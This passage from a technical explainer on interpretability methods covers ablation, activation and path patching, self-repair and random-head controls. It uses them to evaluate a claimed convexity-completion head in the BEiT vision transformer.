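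Scaling the first layer-0 head to 0.3 reduces the convex evidence to 0.9. The final score becomes 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the network switches to the concave completion. The scaled head has no direct effect, and the score at the hidden patch stays at zero until the last layer, with or without the intervention. The comparison still takes place in layer 5, because swapping the two strengths just before that layer in the unscaled network reverses the answer from +2 to −2.

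## What ablation and patching show about where the choice is made

As the last toy network illustrates, scaling L0H9 doesn't show where BEiT compares the two completions. Ablation and activation patching can narrow the search. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another image. Arnold and Gröbner report no patching, so the BEiT experiments below are proposals. The closest published example comes from a vision transformer that counts shapes.

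### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

To remove a head, researchers have to replace its output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, which is the same as scaling with α = 0. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of images. Resampling ablation uses the head's output on another image drawn at random. A single draw can be unrepresentative, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation in their language model.

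Suppose L0H9's output is a single number that equals 6 on one dart and averages 5 over all darts and 2 over photographs.

| Replacement | New output | What the replacement removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | Everything the head adds |
| Average over photographs | 2 | Whatever differs between this dart and a typical photograph |
| Average over darts | 5 | Whatever differs between this dart and a typical dart |
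| Output on another dart | 4, for example | Information about this dart, with information about the other dart in its place |

The test of the seeding hypothesis depends on what replaces the head's output. If L0H9 pushes every dart toward the convex completion by about the same amount, replacing its output with the average over darts preserves that push, and BEiT's completions should stay convex. The head would then look unimportant, even though zero ablation might reverse the completion. Together, these results would suggest that L0H9 supplies a constant bias rather than responding to the shape of each dart.

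Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Zero does have a simple meaning for a head's output, since the head then adds nothing to the residual stream. But BEiT's later layers were trained with L0H9 present, so a residual stream without its contribution may be unlike any they received in training.

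### Damage from unnatural activations

An ablation can therefore lower performance because the replacement is unnatural, even if the model didn't need the removed information. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) measures this problem in DINO models, which learn without labels. Some of these models have registers, four extra vectors that correspond to no patch and that the model can use to store information about the whole image. Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers after each layer and measured how well a linear classifier could identify ImageNet photographs from the resulting features. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent for the small versions of two models.

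| Registers replaced with | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 |
| Their average at that layer | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 62.0 |

Registers from other images worked just as well as the originals, so the models needed plausible vectors in those positions, not information about the particular photograph. Zero ablation alone would have made the registers appear to hold information that the classifier needs. Zeroing the registers also disturbed the rest of the network much more than replacing them did. On a scale where 0 means identical attention patterns, zeroing DINOv3's registers changed the patterns in the last layer by 0.18, while replacing them with their average changed the patterns by 0.001.

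A replacement may be harmless simply because it changed very little. In DINOv3, the patch vectors after the plausible replacements were almost identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means the same direction). The DINOv2 result is stronger evidence, because accuracy held up even though the similarity fell to about 0.95.

Zeroing a head should do less damage than zeroing a register, because it removes one term from a sum rather than the entire vector at that position, but the damage may not be negligible. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and measured the effect on the final normalization at the 2% of text positions where the head contributed most directly to the correct next word. Zero ablation reduced the number that normalization divides by at all of these positions, which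 enlarged all the remaining contributions to the output. Resampling did so at about 91% of them. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct word even though the head had been supporting it.

Scaling L0H9 to 0.3 moves its output 70% of the way to zero, so a similar side effect could contribute to BEiT's concave completions. Moving the output 70% of the way to its average over photographs would be a useful comparison. If both treatments made the completions concave, an unnatural activation would be a less likely explanation. If only the move toward zero did, the result would be ambiguous, because the average over photographs might preserve the convex bias.

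### Patching between a clear image and an ambiguous one

Activation patching requires two inputs that differ in the property under study, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's example prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, and replaces selected activations with the saved ones before the later layers run. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching should move the answer from Rome toward Paris only at components that handle the difference between the landmarks.

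The graded series of darts proposed earlier, in which only the depth of the notch varies, would provide such pairs. As the source, a researcher could use a dart with a notch deep enough that BEiT clearly leaves it open. The target would be a dart that BEiT finds ambiguous, with a preference score S near zero. The effect of a patch is then

share moved = [S(patched target) − S(target)] / [S(source) − S(target)]

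Suppose the source scores −3.5, the target scores +0.5, and the patched target scores −1.5. The share moved is (−1.5 − 0.5) / (−3.5 − 0.5) = 50%. A patch that moved only 20% would bring the score to −0.3, which also reverses the completion. With an ambiguous target, counting reversals would make these two patches look equally strong.

The researcher would repeat this at every layer for different groups of patches, such as the hidden patches, the visible patches along the notch, and the distant background. Transplanting the distant background in the early layers should have almost no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this kind of control, along with tests on new examples. A source with a clear convex completion should move the score in the other direction.

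Toy models A and B, which had identical preference curves, show how to interpret the results. Model A compares the evidence in layer 5, and model B in layer 0. Suppose the target has evidence of strength 2 for each completion, so its score is 0, and the source has evidence of strength 1 for convex and 3 for concave, so its score is −2. The table gives the share moved.

| When the patch is made | Model A, visible patches | Model A, hidden patch | Model B, visible patches | Model B, hidden patch |
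|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before layer 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Just before any of layers 1 to 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| After layer 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Influence shifts from the visible patches to the hidden one in layer 5 of model A and in layer 0 of model B. This shift would probably be gradual in BEiT, because many heads can carry evidence to many hidden patches.

The model can compare the evidence in an earlier layer than the one that passes influence to the hidden patch. In a third toy model, C, a head in layer 2 compares the evidence and writes the result into the visible patches, and a head in layer 5 copies that result to the hidden patch. Patching all the visible patches just before layer 5 would overwrite the result and move 100% of the score, as in model A. A researcher could tell the two models apart by transplanting only the output of the layer-2 head, which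 would move the score in C but not in A, where layer 2 adds nothing.

The transplant can also run in the opposite direction, from the ambiguous dart into the clear one. Heimersheim and Nanda say that the two directions test different things. Inserting activations from the clear concave dart into the ambiguous run tests whether they are sufficient to produce a concave completion, while the reverse tests whether the clear run's own activations were necessary to maintain it.

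Late activations pass the sufficiency test easily. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer because its saved value already reflects the head's output. In BEiT, transplanting the final vectors of all the hidden patches would move 100% of the score, whatever the earlier layers had computed.

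### What a counting model stores and what it uses

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching in both directions and compared the results with those from linear probes. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count one to ten black shapes per image. The shapes were squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three. The model reached 100% accuracy on training and test images.

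Their main pair was an image with two shapes and the same image with one shape removed. They copied activations between the two runs at each layer and measured the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1". They also trained probes to decode the count from a single patch or from the CLS vector, the extra vector at the front of the sequence that collects information for the classifier.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
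|---|---|---|---|
| Transplanting the patches where one image has an extra shape | Changes the count | No change | No change |
| Transplanting a shape present in both images | No change | Changes the count | No change |
| Transplanting the CLS vector | No change | No change | Changes the count |
| Decoding the count from an object patch | Poor | Improving but imprecise | Above 90% accuracy |
| Decoding the count from the CLS vector | Poor | Above 90% accuracy | High accuracy |

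The most surprising result came from the shape present in both images, whose pixels were identical in each. Transplanting its middle-layer activation from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse transplant changed it from 2 to 1. By the middle layers, the object patches contained information about the rest of the image, and later layers used it.

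In the final layers, probes decoded the count accurately from the object patches, but transplanting those patches had no effect. Patches cannot affect the CLS vector after the last attention sublayer, but the object patches lost their influence earlier than that. In a test with four shapes, Huang and Chang transplanted the rectangle into a version of the image that contained only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 when they did this at layers 6 to 8, but stayed at 1 from layer 9 onward.

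Decoding may have been poor in the middle layers because the probe had to distinguish ten counts, whereas the transplant only had to change the answer from "1" to "2". A patch could encode roughly "more than one shape" without specifying how many. The partial effects fit this explanation. With three shapes, transplanting the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. With four shapes, transplanting the rectangle and one square together raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, and no combination with two squares reached 4. Information spread across several patches could also influence the answer without being decodable from any one of them.

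Huang and Chang tested 20 image pairs on a single trained model and call their explanation of how the count moves between patches preliminary. Their images also have one correct answer, so the study does not directly test ambiguity. But its results affect how to interpret a probe on BEiT. The count could be decoded from the CLS vector in the middle layers, but transplanting that vector there did not change the answer, possibly because later attention layers were still updating it. Similarly, a probe might predict BEiT's completion from the hidden patches at layer 6 while the visible patches could still reverse it.

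### Tracing the route from L0H9

Ordinary patching changes everything that depends on the patched activation. Path patching changes only one connection between two components. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) credits its development to two papers from 2023. Applied to BEiT, it could identify the later heads that carry L0H9's effect. For a later head R, the procedure would be:

1. Run BEiT on a dart and save every component's output.
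2. Recompute R's output as if L0H9 were scaled to 0.3, with all the other components that feed into R held at their saved values.
3. Run BEiT again with L0H9 unscaled, insert R's recomputed output, and let everything after R respond.
4. Record the change in the preference score.

The researcher would then do the same for the other 131 later heads and the 12 MLPs. Every route from L0H9 to the output is either direct or passes first through one of these 144 components, counting the head already tested. If the effects are additive, the direct effect and the 144 changes therefore sum to the total effect.

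In the invented example from the previous section, scaling L0H9 lowered the score by 1.5, of which 0.035 was direct. Suppose path patching gave a change of −1.1 through one head in layer 5 and −0.365 through all the other components combined. Most of L0H9's effect would then pass first through the layer-5 head, and the researcher could repeat the procedure from that head to find the next component. In practice, the changes may not sum to the total because attention and normalization are nonlinear.

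Heimersheim and Nanda also use path patching to distinguish mediation, where L0H9 affects the score only through R, from amplification, where L0H9 affects the score directly and R reads the same signal and strengthens it. Ordinary patching gives the same result for both. L0H9's small attribution makes it more likely that most of its effect is mediated.

A finer version would patch R's queries, keys and values separately. If patching the queries or keys reproduces the effect, L0H9 influences where R attends, and if patching the values does, L0H9 influences what R moves between patches. This would greatly reduce the number of possible mechanisms, but it would not identify the signal's content, because a convexity signal could travel by either route.

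### Two heads that can replace each other, or need each other

Testing heads one at a time can miss heads that matter. Suppose two heads, P and Q, each output 1 on a clear convex image and 0 on a clear concave image, and a later component combines their outputs into a score. The score could be twice the larger output if either head suffices (an OR gate), twice the smaller output if both are needed (an AND gate), or the sum if their effects add (an ADDER gate). These gate names come from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

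| Combination | Convex image, with P set to its concave value | Concave image, with P set to its convex value |
|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (OR) | Score stays at 2 | Score rises from 0 to 2 |
| Both needed (AND) | Score falls from 2 to 0 | Score stays at 0 |
| Effects add (ADDER) | Score falls from 2 to 1 | Score rises from 0 to 1 |

When either head is enough, removing only P or only Q has no effect, but removing both lowers the score from 2 to 0. When both heads are needed, restoring only one has no effect. Testing both removal and restoration distinguishes all three cases.

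Chen and colleagues classify connections inside language models by comparing a removal test with a restoration test. A connection that matters only in the removal test belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only in the restoration test belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters in both belongs to an ADDER gate. The classification works only if the two tests are about equally sensitive. If the restoration test is stricter, it misses some additive connections, which then look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates usually connect backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths with different functions that the task requires.

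Scaling L0H9 alone changed BEiT's completions, so no other head seems to replace it fully on these darts. L0H9 could still be half of an AND gate, where the effect also requires another component. Inserting its output from a convex run into a concave run would then do nothing, even though the head matters. Conversely, a head that had no effect when scaled alone could be half of an OR gate, where another component can produce the effect without it.

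The number of combinations to search for such partners grows quickly with group size. BEiT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A researcher could test all the pairs on a small set of darts, but would have to choose which larger groups to test, for example by using the heads' attributions.

### Later components that compensate

In the OR gate, P and Q are both active in the normal run, whereas in self-repair, later components change their behaviour after a removal. McGrath and colleagues found that removing an attention layer from the middle of their language model had only about 30% of the expected effect, because changes in later layers made up for the other 70%. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. They trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout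 cannot explain the compensation.

A model can compensate for a removed component even if no other component takes over its work. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to an answer's score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 1, the two together add 0.3. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda also found that the final normalization accounted for a substantial part of self-repair, perhaps 30%. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one text position to another, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

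L9H6, the head that opposes the convex completion in BEiT, may oppose it less when other heads support it less. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that oppose the leading answer accounted for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small after three heads that supported it were removed. If L9H6 works similarly, its concave contribution should shrink when L0H9 is scaled down and the convex completion loses its lead. If L9H6 instead carries independent evidence of the notch, its contribution should stay about the same.

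There is little evidence for self-repair in vision transformers. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues think it probably explains why removing some heads barely affected their CLIP encoder, but they did not measure whether later components changed. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports the effect of removing each of the 144 heads in a smaller CLIP encoder, one at a time. Removing some of them made the encoder better at matching images with captions, raising average recall by up to 1.2%. Those heads might oppose correct answers, as L9H6 opposes the convex completion, or they might just add noise.

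There is also indirect evidence against one mechanism of self-repair, in which removing a layer also removes the next layer's opposition to it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tended to partly reverse what the layer before it added to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The paper cites earlier work on vision transformers that found positive similarity between layers. If layers in vision transformers mostly reinforce each other, there is less opposition to remove. But GPT-2 also lacked this reversal, and GPT-2 Small still showed self-repair, so a positive average in vision transformers doesn't rule out compensation by individual heads.

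A direct test would apply Rushing and Nanda's measure to BEiT:

self-repair = change in S − change in the head's direct effect

For a head that favours the convex completion, a positive result means that later components compensate for part of the lost effect, which is called self-repair. Scaling L0H9 changed the completions despite any self-repair, so the finding that this head matters still holds. The greater risk is that self-repair hides other heads with a similar role, which would make L0H9 look more exceptional than it is.

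### Necessary, sufficient and still not unique

Even a large effect from removing part of a model can be uninformative, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They studied features, which are learned directions in the residual stream that each respond to a recognizable pattern. For 1,500 ImageNet photographs, they selected the features that seemed most important to a classifier's answer. They removed a feature by setting it to its median value. The percentages below are averages over selections of different sizes.

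| Features selected | Score lost when the selected features are removed | Score kept when only the selected features remain |
|---|---|---|
| The most important | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| At random | 78.1% | 30.2% |

Removing random features did almost as much damage as removing the important ones. The difference between the two groups was much clearer when only the features from one group were kept. Many parts of this classifier are therefore necessary, in that removing them does damage, but few are sufficient. The percentages do not apply to L0H9, because a single attention head is a much smaller part of the model than these sets of features.

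Tests of sufficiency don't identify a single location either. In the toy network at the end of the previous section, a layer-5 head compares the evidence from a convex head and a concave head in layer 0. The score is +2 on an image with strengths 3 and 1, and −2 on a second image with strengths 1 and 3. The table lists several interventions on the first image.

| Intervention on the first image | Score | Conclusion |
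|---|---|---|
| Set the convex layer-0 head to zero | −1 | The head is necessary for the convex answer when zero replaces its output |
| Set the layer-5 head to zero | 0 | The same holds for this head |
| Insert both layer-0 outputs from the second image | −2 | Together, these outputs are sufficient to reverse the answer on this image |
| Insert the layer-5 output from the second image | −2 | This output is sufficient on its own |
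| Set the convex head's output to zero only where the layer-5 head reads it | −1 | The convex head acts through the layer-5 head |

Layers 0 and 5 both pass a necessity test and a sufficiency test. The interventions support identifying layer 0 as the earliest place where an intervention can reverse the answer, and layer 5 as the place where the network compares the evidence. Either could be called the place where the choice is made, depending on which definition is used.

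Arnold and Gröbner's scaling experiment on BEiT corresponds to the first row, except that they scaled L0H9's output to 0.3 times its normal value instead of zero. The experiment supports the claim that L0H9 at full strength is necessary for BEiT to complete these darts as convex. To test sufficiency, they could take L0H9's output from a dart that BEiT completes as convex and insert it into a run on a dart that BEiT leaves open. If BEiT then completed the second dart as convex, this would show that the head can produce a convex completion in that context, but a head in the last layer might pass the same test.

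## Testing whether an effect belongs to one head

Scaling L0H9 shifts completions toward concave, but this sets the head apart only if scaling other heads has a smaller effect. Arnold and Gröbner don't report that comparison. In a random-head control, the researcher repeats the intervention on many randomly chosen heads and checks where the selected head's effect ranks among theirs.

### Twelve ways of selecting heads

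Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used such controls on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Earlier studies had claimed that certain heads in such models carry information from the relevant part of an image to the answer. Those studies identified the heads by measuring attention, so their results could depend on how they measured it.

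Kadir and Sonntag showed the model strips of six pictures, one of which was the target. They ranked the heads by how much attention each gave to the target and kept the top 100, about 9% of the total. They did this in 12 ways, combining two kinds of picture (comic panels or photographs), two kinds of question and three ways of measuring attention. The question either gave the target's position or named an object, as in "Find the truck." They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the question tokens or the answer tokens.

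The selection of heads depended heavily on the pictures, the question, and where attention was measured. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. The median number of shared heads was 84 when the pictures changed, 55 when the question changed, and 49 when attention was measured in a different place.

### Steering the heads and masking them

For the steering test, Kadir and Sonntag arranged four photographs in a grid and asked a question with four possible answers. They forced the selected heads to attend to one photograph:

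steering score = P(correct answer, heads forced to the correct photograph) − P(correct answer, heads forced to a wrong one)

For the masking test, they asked what a single photograph showed and stopped the selected heads from attending to the image at all:

masking score = drop in P(correct answer) when the photograph shows the object − drop when it shows something else

The steering test measures whether a set of heads can change the model's answer, and the masking test measures whether the model depends on them to process the image. Both used 400 test items. For each selected set, Kadir and Sonntag drew 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer but none of the selected heads.

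| | Steering | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the 12 selected sets | −0.30 to +0.17 | −0.01 to +0.13 |
| Random sets | Single sets from −0.34 to +0.84 | Averages within 0.004 of zero |
| Selected sets that beat all 20 of their random sets | 0 | 7 |
| Selected sets that pass after correction for 12 tests | 0 | 2 |

No selected set of heads steered the model significantly better than random sets matched by layer. One of the sets that mattered most in the masking test scored 0.148 on steering, while its random sets averaged 0.147. Forcing 100 heads to attend to one photograph can change the model's answer even if those heads don't normally carry the relevant information.

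The wide range of random scores makes a single control nearly useless for this test. Almost any selected set would seem to steer well compared with the random set that scored −0.34, but almost none would compared with the one that scored +0.84. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two recent studies of such heads each used only one random set. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar problem in the language model Pythia 1B, where the first random set gave an effect of 36% but eight further sets averaged 8%. The paper recommends at least five draws when a control shows a large or unexpected effect.

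The steering result may apply only to very strong interventions. Kadir and Sonntag used a setting that gives the chosen photograph practically all of a head's attention. In a pilot with a much weaker setting, two selected sets scored 0.87 and 0.79, above all five of their random sets. At full strength, four sets also beat all 20 controls that matched them in both layers and amount of attention to images, though those controls varied just as widely.

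The masking result is much clearer. The two sets of heads that passed came from questions that named an object, with attention measured from the question's tokens. They scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of their controls, which were 250 random sets for each. But masking them lowered the probability of the correct answer only from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model could still get most of the information it needed through other heads.

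These are sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model, and the interventions changed where the heads attended, not the size of their output. The numbers therefore don't apply to L0H9, but testing it still requires many controls. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* also used random controls to support a claim about an image model. It identified heads that seemed to interfere with a CLIP classifier on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. It reports that removing these heads raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 47.0% to 60.1%. Removing random heads instead, in five trials, gave an average accuracy of 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

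### The rank test for L0H9

Kadir and Sonntag turned each comparison into a p-value by ranking:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The p-value is p = (b + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of controls and b is the number that score at least as high as the selected set. Adding one to each counts the selected set itself, so p can never be zero. For the selected set that came closest to passing the steering test, two of the 20 controls scored at least as high, so p = 3/21, or 0.14.

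The number of controls limits how small p can get. With 20 controls, the lowest possible value is 1/21, about 0.048, which is too high when a researcher tests 12 sets. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11 and so on, so 0.048 would become 0.57. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 controls for the two most promising sets. Each had p = 1/251, or 0.048 after correction. This is close to the usual 0.05 threshold despite the very large effect, because a rank test doesn't measure how far the selected set lies above its controls.

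For BEiT, the number of heads sets the limit. Arnold and Gröbner do not state which size of BEiT they used, but they count layer 9 among the later layers, which fits Bao and colleagues' 12-layer base model better than their 24-layer large one.

| L0H9 compared with | Controls | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| The other heads of layer 0 | 11 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| All other heads | 143 | 1/144 ≈ 0.007 |

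A layer-matched test therefore can't reach 0.05, even if L0H9 has by far the largest effect in its layer. If two other heads in layer 0 had effects at least as large, p would be 3/12, or 0.25. A comparison with all heads can reach 0.05, but it isn't layer-matched. Every later layer builds on layer 0, so L0H9 could rank first overall because it is in layer 0.

A researcher who scaled all 144 heads could report both ranks and the size of every effect. If L0H9 shifted the preference score by 1.5 and no other layer-0 head shifted it by more than 0.1, the result would be convincing despite p = 0.083. If the second-ranked head shifted it by 1.4, L0H9 would still rank first, but the effect would hardly be specific to it.

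Scaling heads one at a time can also miss shared effects. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, blocked the flow of image information through single heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit. They then blocked many random combinations of heads and fitted a linear model:

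predicted logit = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Here xₕ is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and θₕ is the estimate of that head's contribution. Across ten vision-language models, the fit explained more than 77% of the variation on average. For BEiT, the same method, with the preference score in place of the logit, would estimate L0H9's contribution across many combinations of the other heads being intact or blocked, so the estimate would depend less on self-repair in any one run.

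### Choosing the best of many results

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found voxels (small volumes of the scan) that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks often makes similar errors.

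Arnold and Gröbner's range of multipliers gives 40 settings for each head and 5,760 for the whole network, excluding α = 1, which changes nothing. Suppose that none of these settings has a true average effect, but the measured shift varies randomly from dart to dart with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the largest average shift toward the concave completion that a researcher should expect if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

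| Settings tried | Best result on 100 darts | Best result on 10,000 darts | The same setting on new darts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 (one head) | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 400 (ten heads) | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 5,760 (all heads) | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0 |

The apparent effect comes entirely from picking the largest error. It disappears with new darts, because their errors didn't influence the choice. The researcher should therefore choose the head and the multiplier on one set of darts, fix both, and measure the effect on another set. In practice, neighbouring multipliers give similar results, so the errors aren't independent and the inflation is smaller than in the table.

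With 10,000 darts, this kind of luck is too small to explain a shift that moves most images across the decision boundary. But selection can also mislead in a way that testing on new darts doesn't correct. If changing any layer-0 head disturbs BEiT, sometimes toward dark tokens and sometimes toward light ones, the setting with the largest shift toward light would produce the same shift on new darts. The shift would be real but unrelated to convexity, and the researcher would have noticed that head only because its disturbance happened to go in the expected direction.

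Giving every control head the same search would remove the advantage L0H9 gets from a specially chosen multiplier α. For each of the 144 heads, the researcher would pick the α that produces the strongest concave shift on the first set of darts, measure the shift at that α on the second set, and then rank the heads.

The number of heads scaled before choosing L0H9 also matters. If attribution alone picked L0H9 before any scaling, and attribution were unrelated to the effect of scaling, L0H9 would have a 1/144 chance of ranking first in the network. If Arnold and Gröbner had scaled eight heads and reported the best, the chance would be 8/144, or 5.6%. They say that the attributions guided their choice, but not how many heads they scaled.

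### Checks for general damage

A head can rank first simply because changing it does the most harm. Kadir and Sonntag tested this possibility with sets of heads that they expected to be disruptive, including three whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. When they blocked these heads' attention to the image, no set had a masking score above 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the selected set in the same test. To check that disrupting these heads could do serious damage, they also blocked their attention to text. For most of the sets, this lowered the probability of the correct answer on a text question by 0.23 to 0.78.

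For BEiT, the solid triangles and masked photographs proposed earlier would reveal general damage and allow a stricter control. If scaling L0H9 to 0.3 lowers BEiT's accuracy on masked photographs by three percentage points, the researcher could change each of the other heads in turn until accuracy falls by the same amount. Scaling L0H9 should still produce more concave darts than these equally harmful changes.

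The same multiplier can also change different heads' outputs by very different amounts. If L0H9's output has length 10, scaling it to 0.3 changes the residual stream by a vector of length 7. The same α changes a head whose output has length 2 by only 1.4. Changing that head's output by 7 would require α = −2.5, which is outside the range that Arnold and Gröbner tried.

Random directions avoid this problem. The researcher takes the part of L0H9's output that scaling removes, applies one random rotation to it at all patches, and subtracts the result instead. The rotation keeps the size of the change but alters its direction. With 999 rotations, the lowest possible p is 1/1000, regardless of the number of heads. This tests whether the direction of L0H9's output matters, but it can't replace the comparison within layer 0, which tests whether another head could do the same. Rotated vectors may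 also be less natural than anything a head would write, which could make them unusually damaging.

### Why a successful edit doesn't confirm a location

Arnold and Gröbner used attribution to locate a head and then treated the effect of scaling it as proof of its role. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this kind of reasoning on facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works in three steps:

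1. Add noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" as the city of the Space Needle fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
2. Restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers.
3. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

An editing method called ROME then replaced the fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers where restoring the activations recovers the most probability.

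The tracing effect did not predict whether an edit would succeed. Over 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. This was partly because ROME succeeded so often at most layers that tracing had little variation left to predict. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, success varied more and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

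They explain that the two methods measure different things. Tracing finds where a fact is present during normal processing, while editing finds where a change can override it. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The tracing result can be correct even if another layer is easier to edit.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes an even stronger case with attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads. Wang and Veitch used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads improved the model's answers far more than doing so at random sets of 16, which looked like good evidence that the probes had found the right heads.

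They then optimized an edit for each set of heads instead of using the simple vector. The random sets now worked about as well as the selected one, and both came close to retraining the full model. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as retraining the model, although none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. The selected heads had originally done better because the simple vector was a weak edit that happened to work better on them.

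This result doesn't apply directly to L0H9, because a trained edit can write new information into the network through almost any head, while scaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the head already writes. Success with L0H9 would still be evidence about that head if few other heads could make the darts concave when scaled, but if many could, it would not show that the preference originates there.

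Later studies give mixed results on how well localization predicts where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing with the success of edits at different layers in two models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA. It was 0.33 in Dream, because edits still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared retraining only the layers identified by a causal test with retraining all layers, and concluded that localized editing is "neither miracle nor mirage." Two simple rules for predicting when localized editing would help failed on new families of models.

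A small trial edit may better predict the effect of a larger one. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that language models' responses to a weak intervention predicted their responses to stronger versions well, while standard localization scores predicted them poorly. For BEiT, a researcher could scale every head to 0.9 and test whether the resulting shifts predict those at 0.3 better than attribution does.

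Arnold and Gröbner suggest that controlling such heads could help in medical imaging, where a model that fills in concave details might hide a sign of disease. For that purpose, the best head to scale is the one that preserves these details with the least harm elsewhere, whether or not it is the source of the convexity prior.

### Other training runs and other models

Retraining BEiT from different random starting weights could result in another head having the same role as L0H9. A replication therefore has to search for the head again, not just scale the head with the same number.

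Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well heads recur across seeds in small language models. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another training run. In an eight-layer model, matched heads had an average similarity of about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Early and late layers were generally more stable than middle ones.

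This is somewhat encouraging for a layer-0 head, but Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early layers resemble one another more, so a close match is easier to find there. Heads with similar attention patterns may also affect the output differently. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that attend to the previous word appeared at a consistent time in training across seeds, but their positions in the network varied. A second BEiT might therefore have a convexity head in another layer, or spread the same function over several heads.

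Training models from new random seeds would also strengthen the layer-matched test. Suppose a researcher trains two new BEiTs, applies the same selection rule to layer 0 of each, and finds both times that the chosen head has the largest scaling effect in its layer. If the rule were unrelated to that effect, the chance of this would be 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. Bao and colleagues' training run took about five days on 16 graphics processors, so two more would be expensive but feasible for a small group.

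Tests on other models show whether a finding holds for more than one design. Kadir and Sonntag's best masking score fell from about 0.125 in their main model to 0.054 in a smaller version and 0.029 in an older one, though it still exceeded all 20 controls in both. Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that they studied only one architecture and only synthetic images. Researchers could use a model such as MAE to test whether early heads influence convex completion in another model, but MAE predicts pixels, so they would need a different preference score.

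### A checklist for single-head claims

- **Controls:** Compare the head with every other head in its layer and in the network, and report all the effects as well as the rank.
- **Selection:** State how many heads and multipliers the search covered, and give the control heads the same search.
- **New images:** Fix the head and the multiplier before measuring the effect on images that played no part in the choice.
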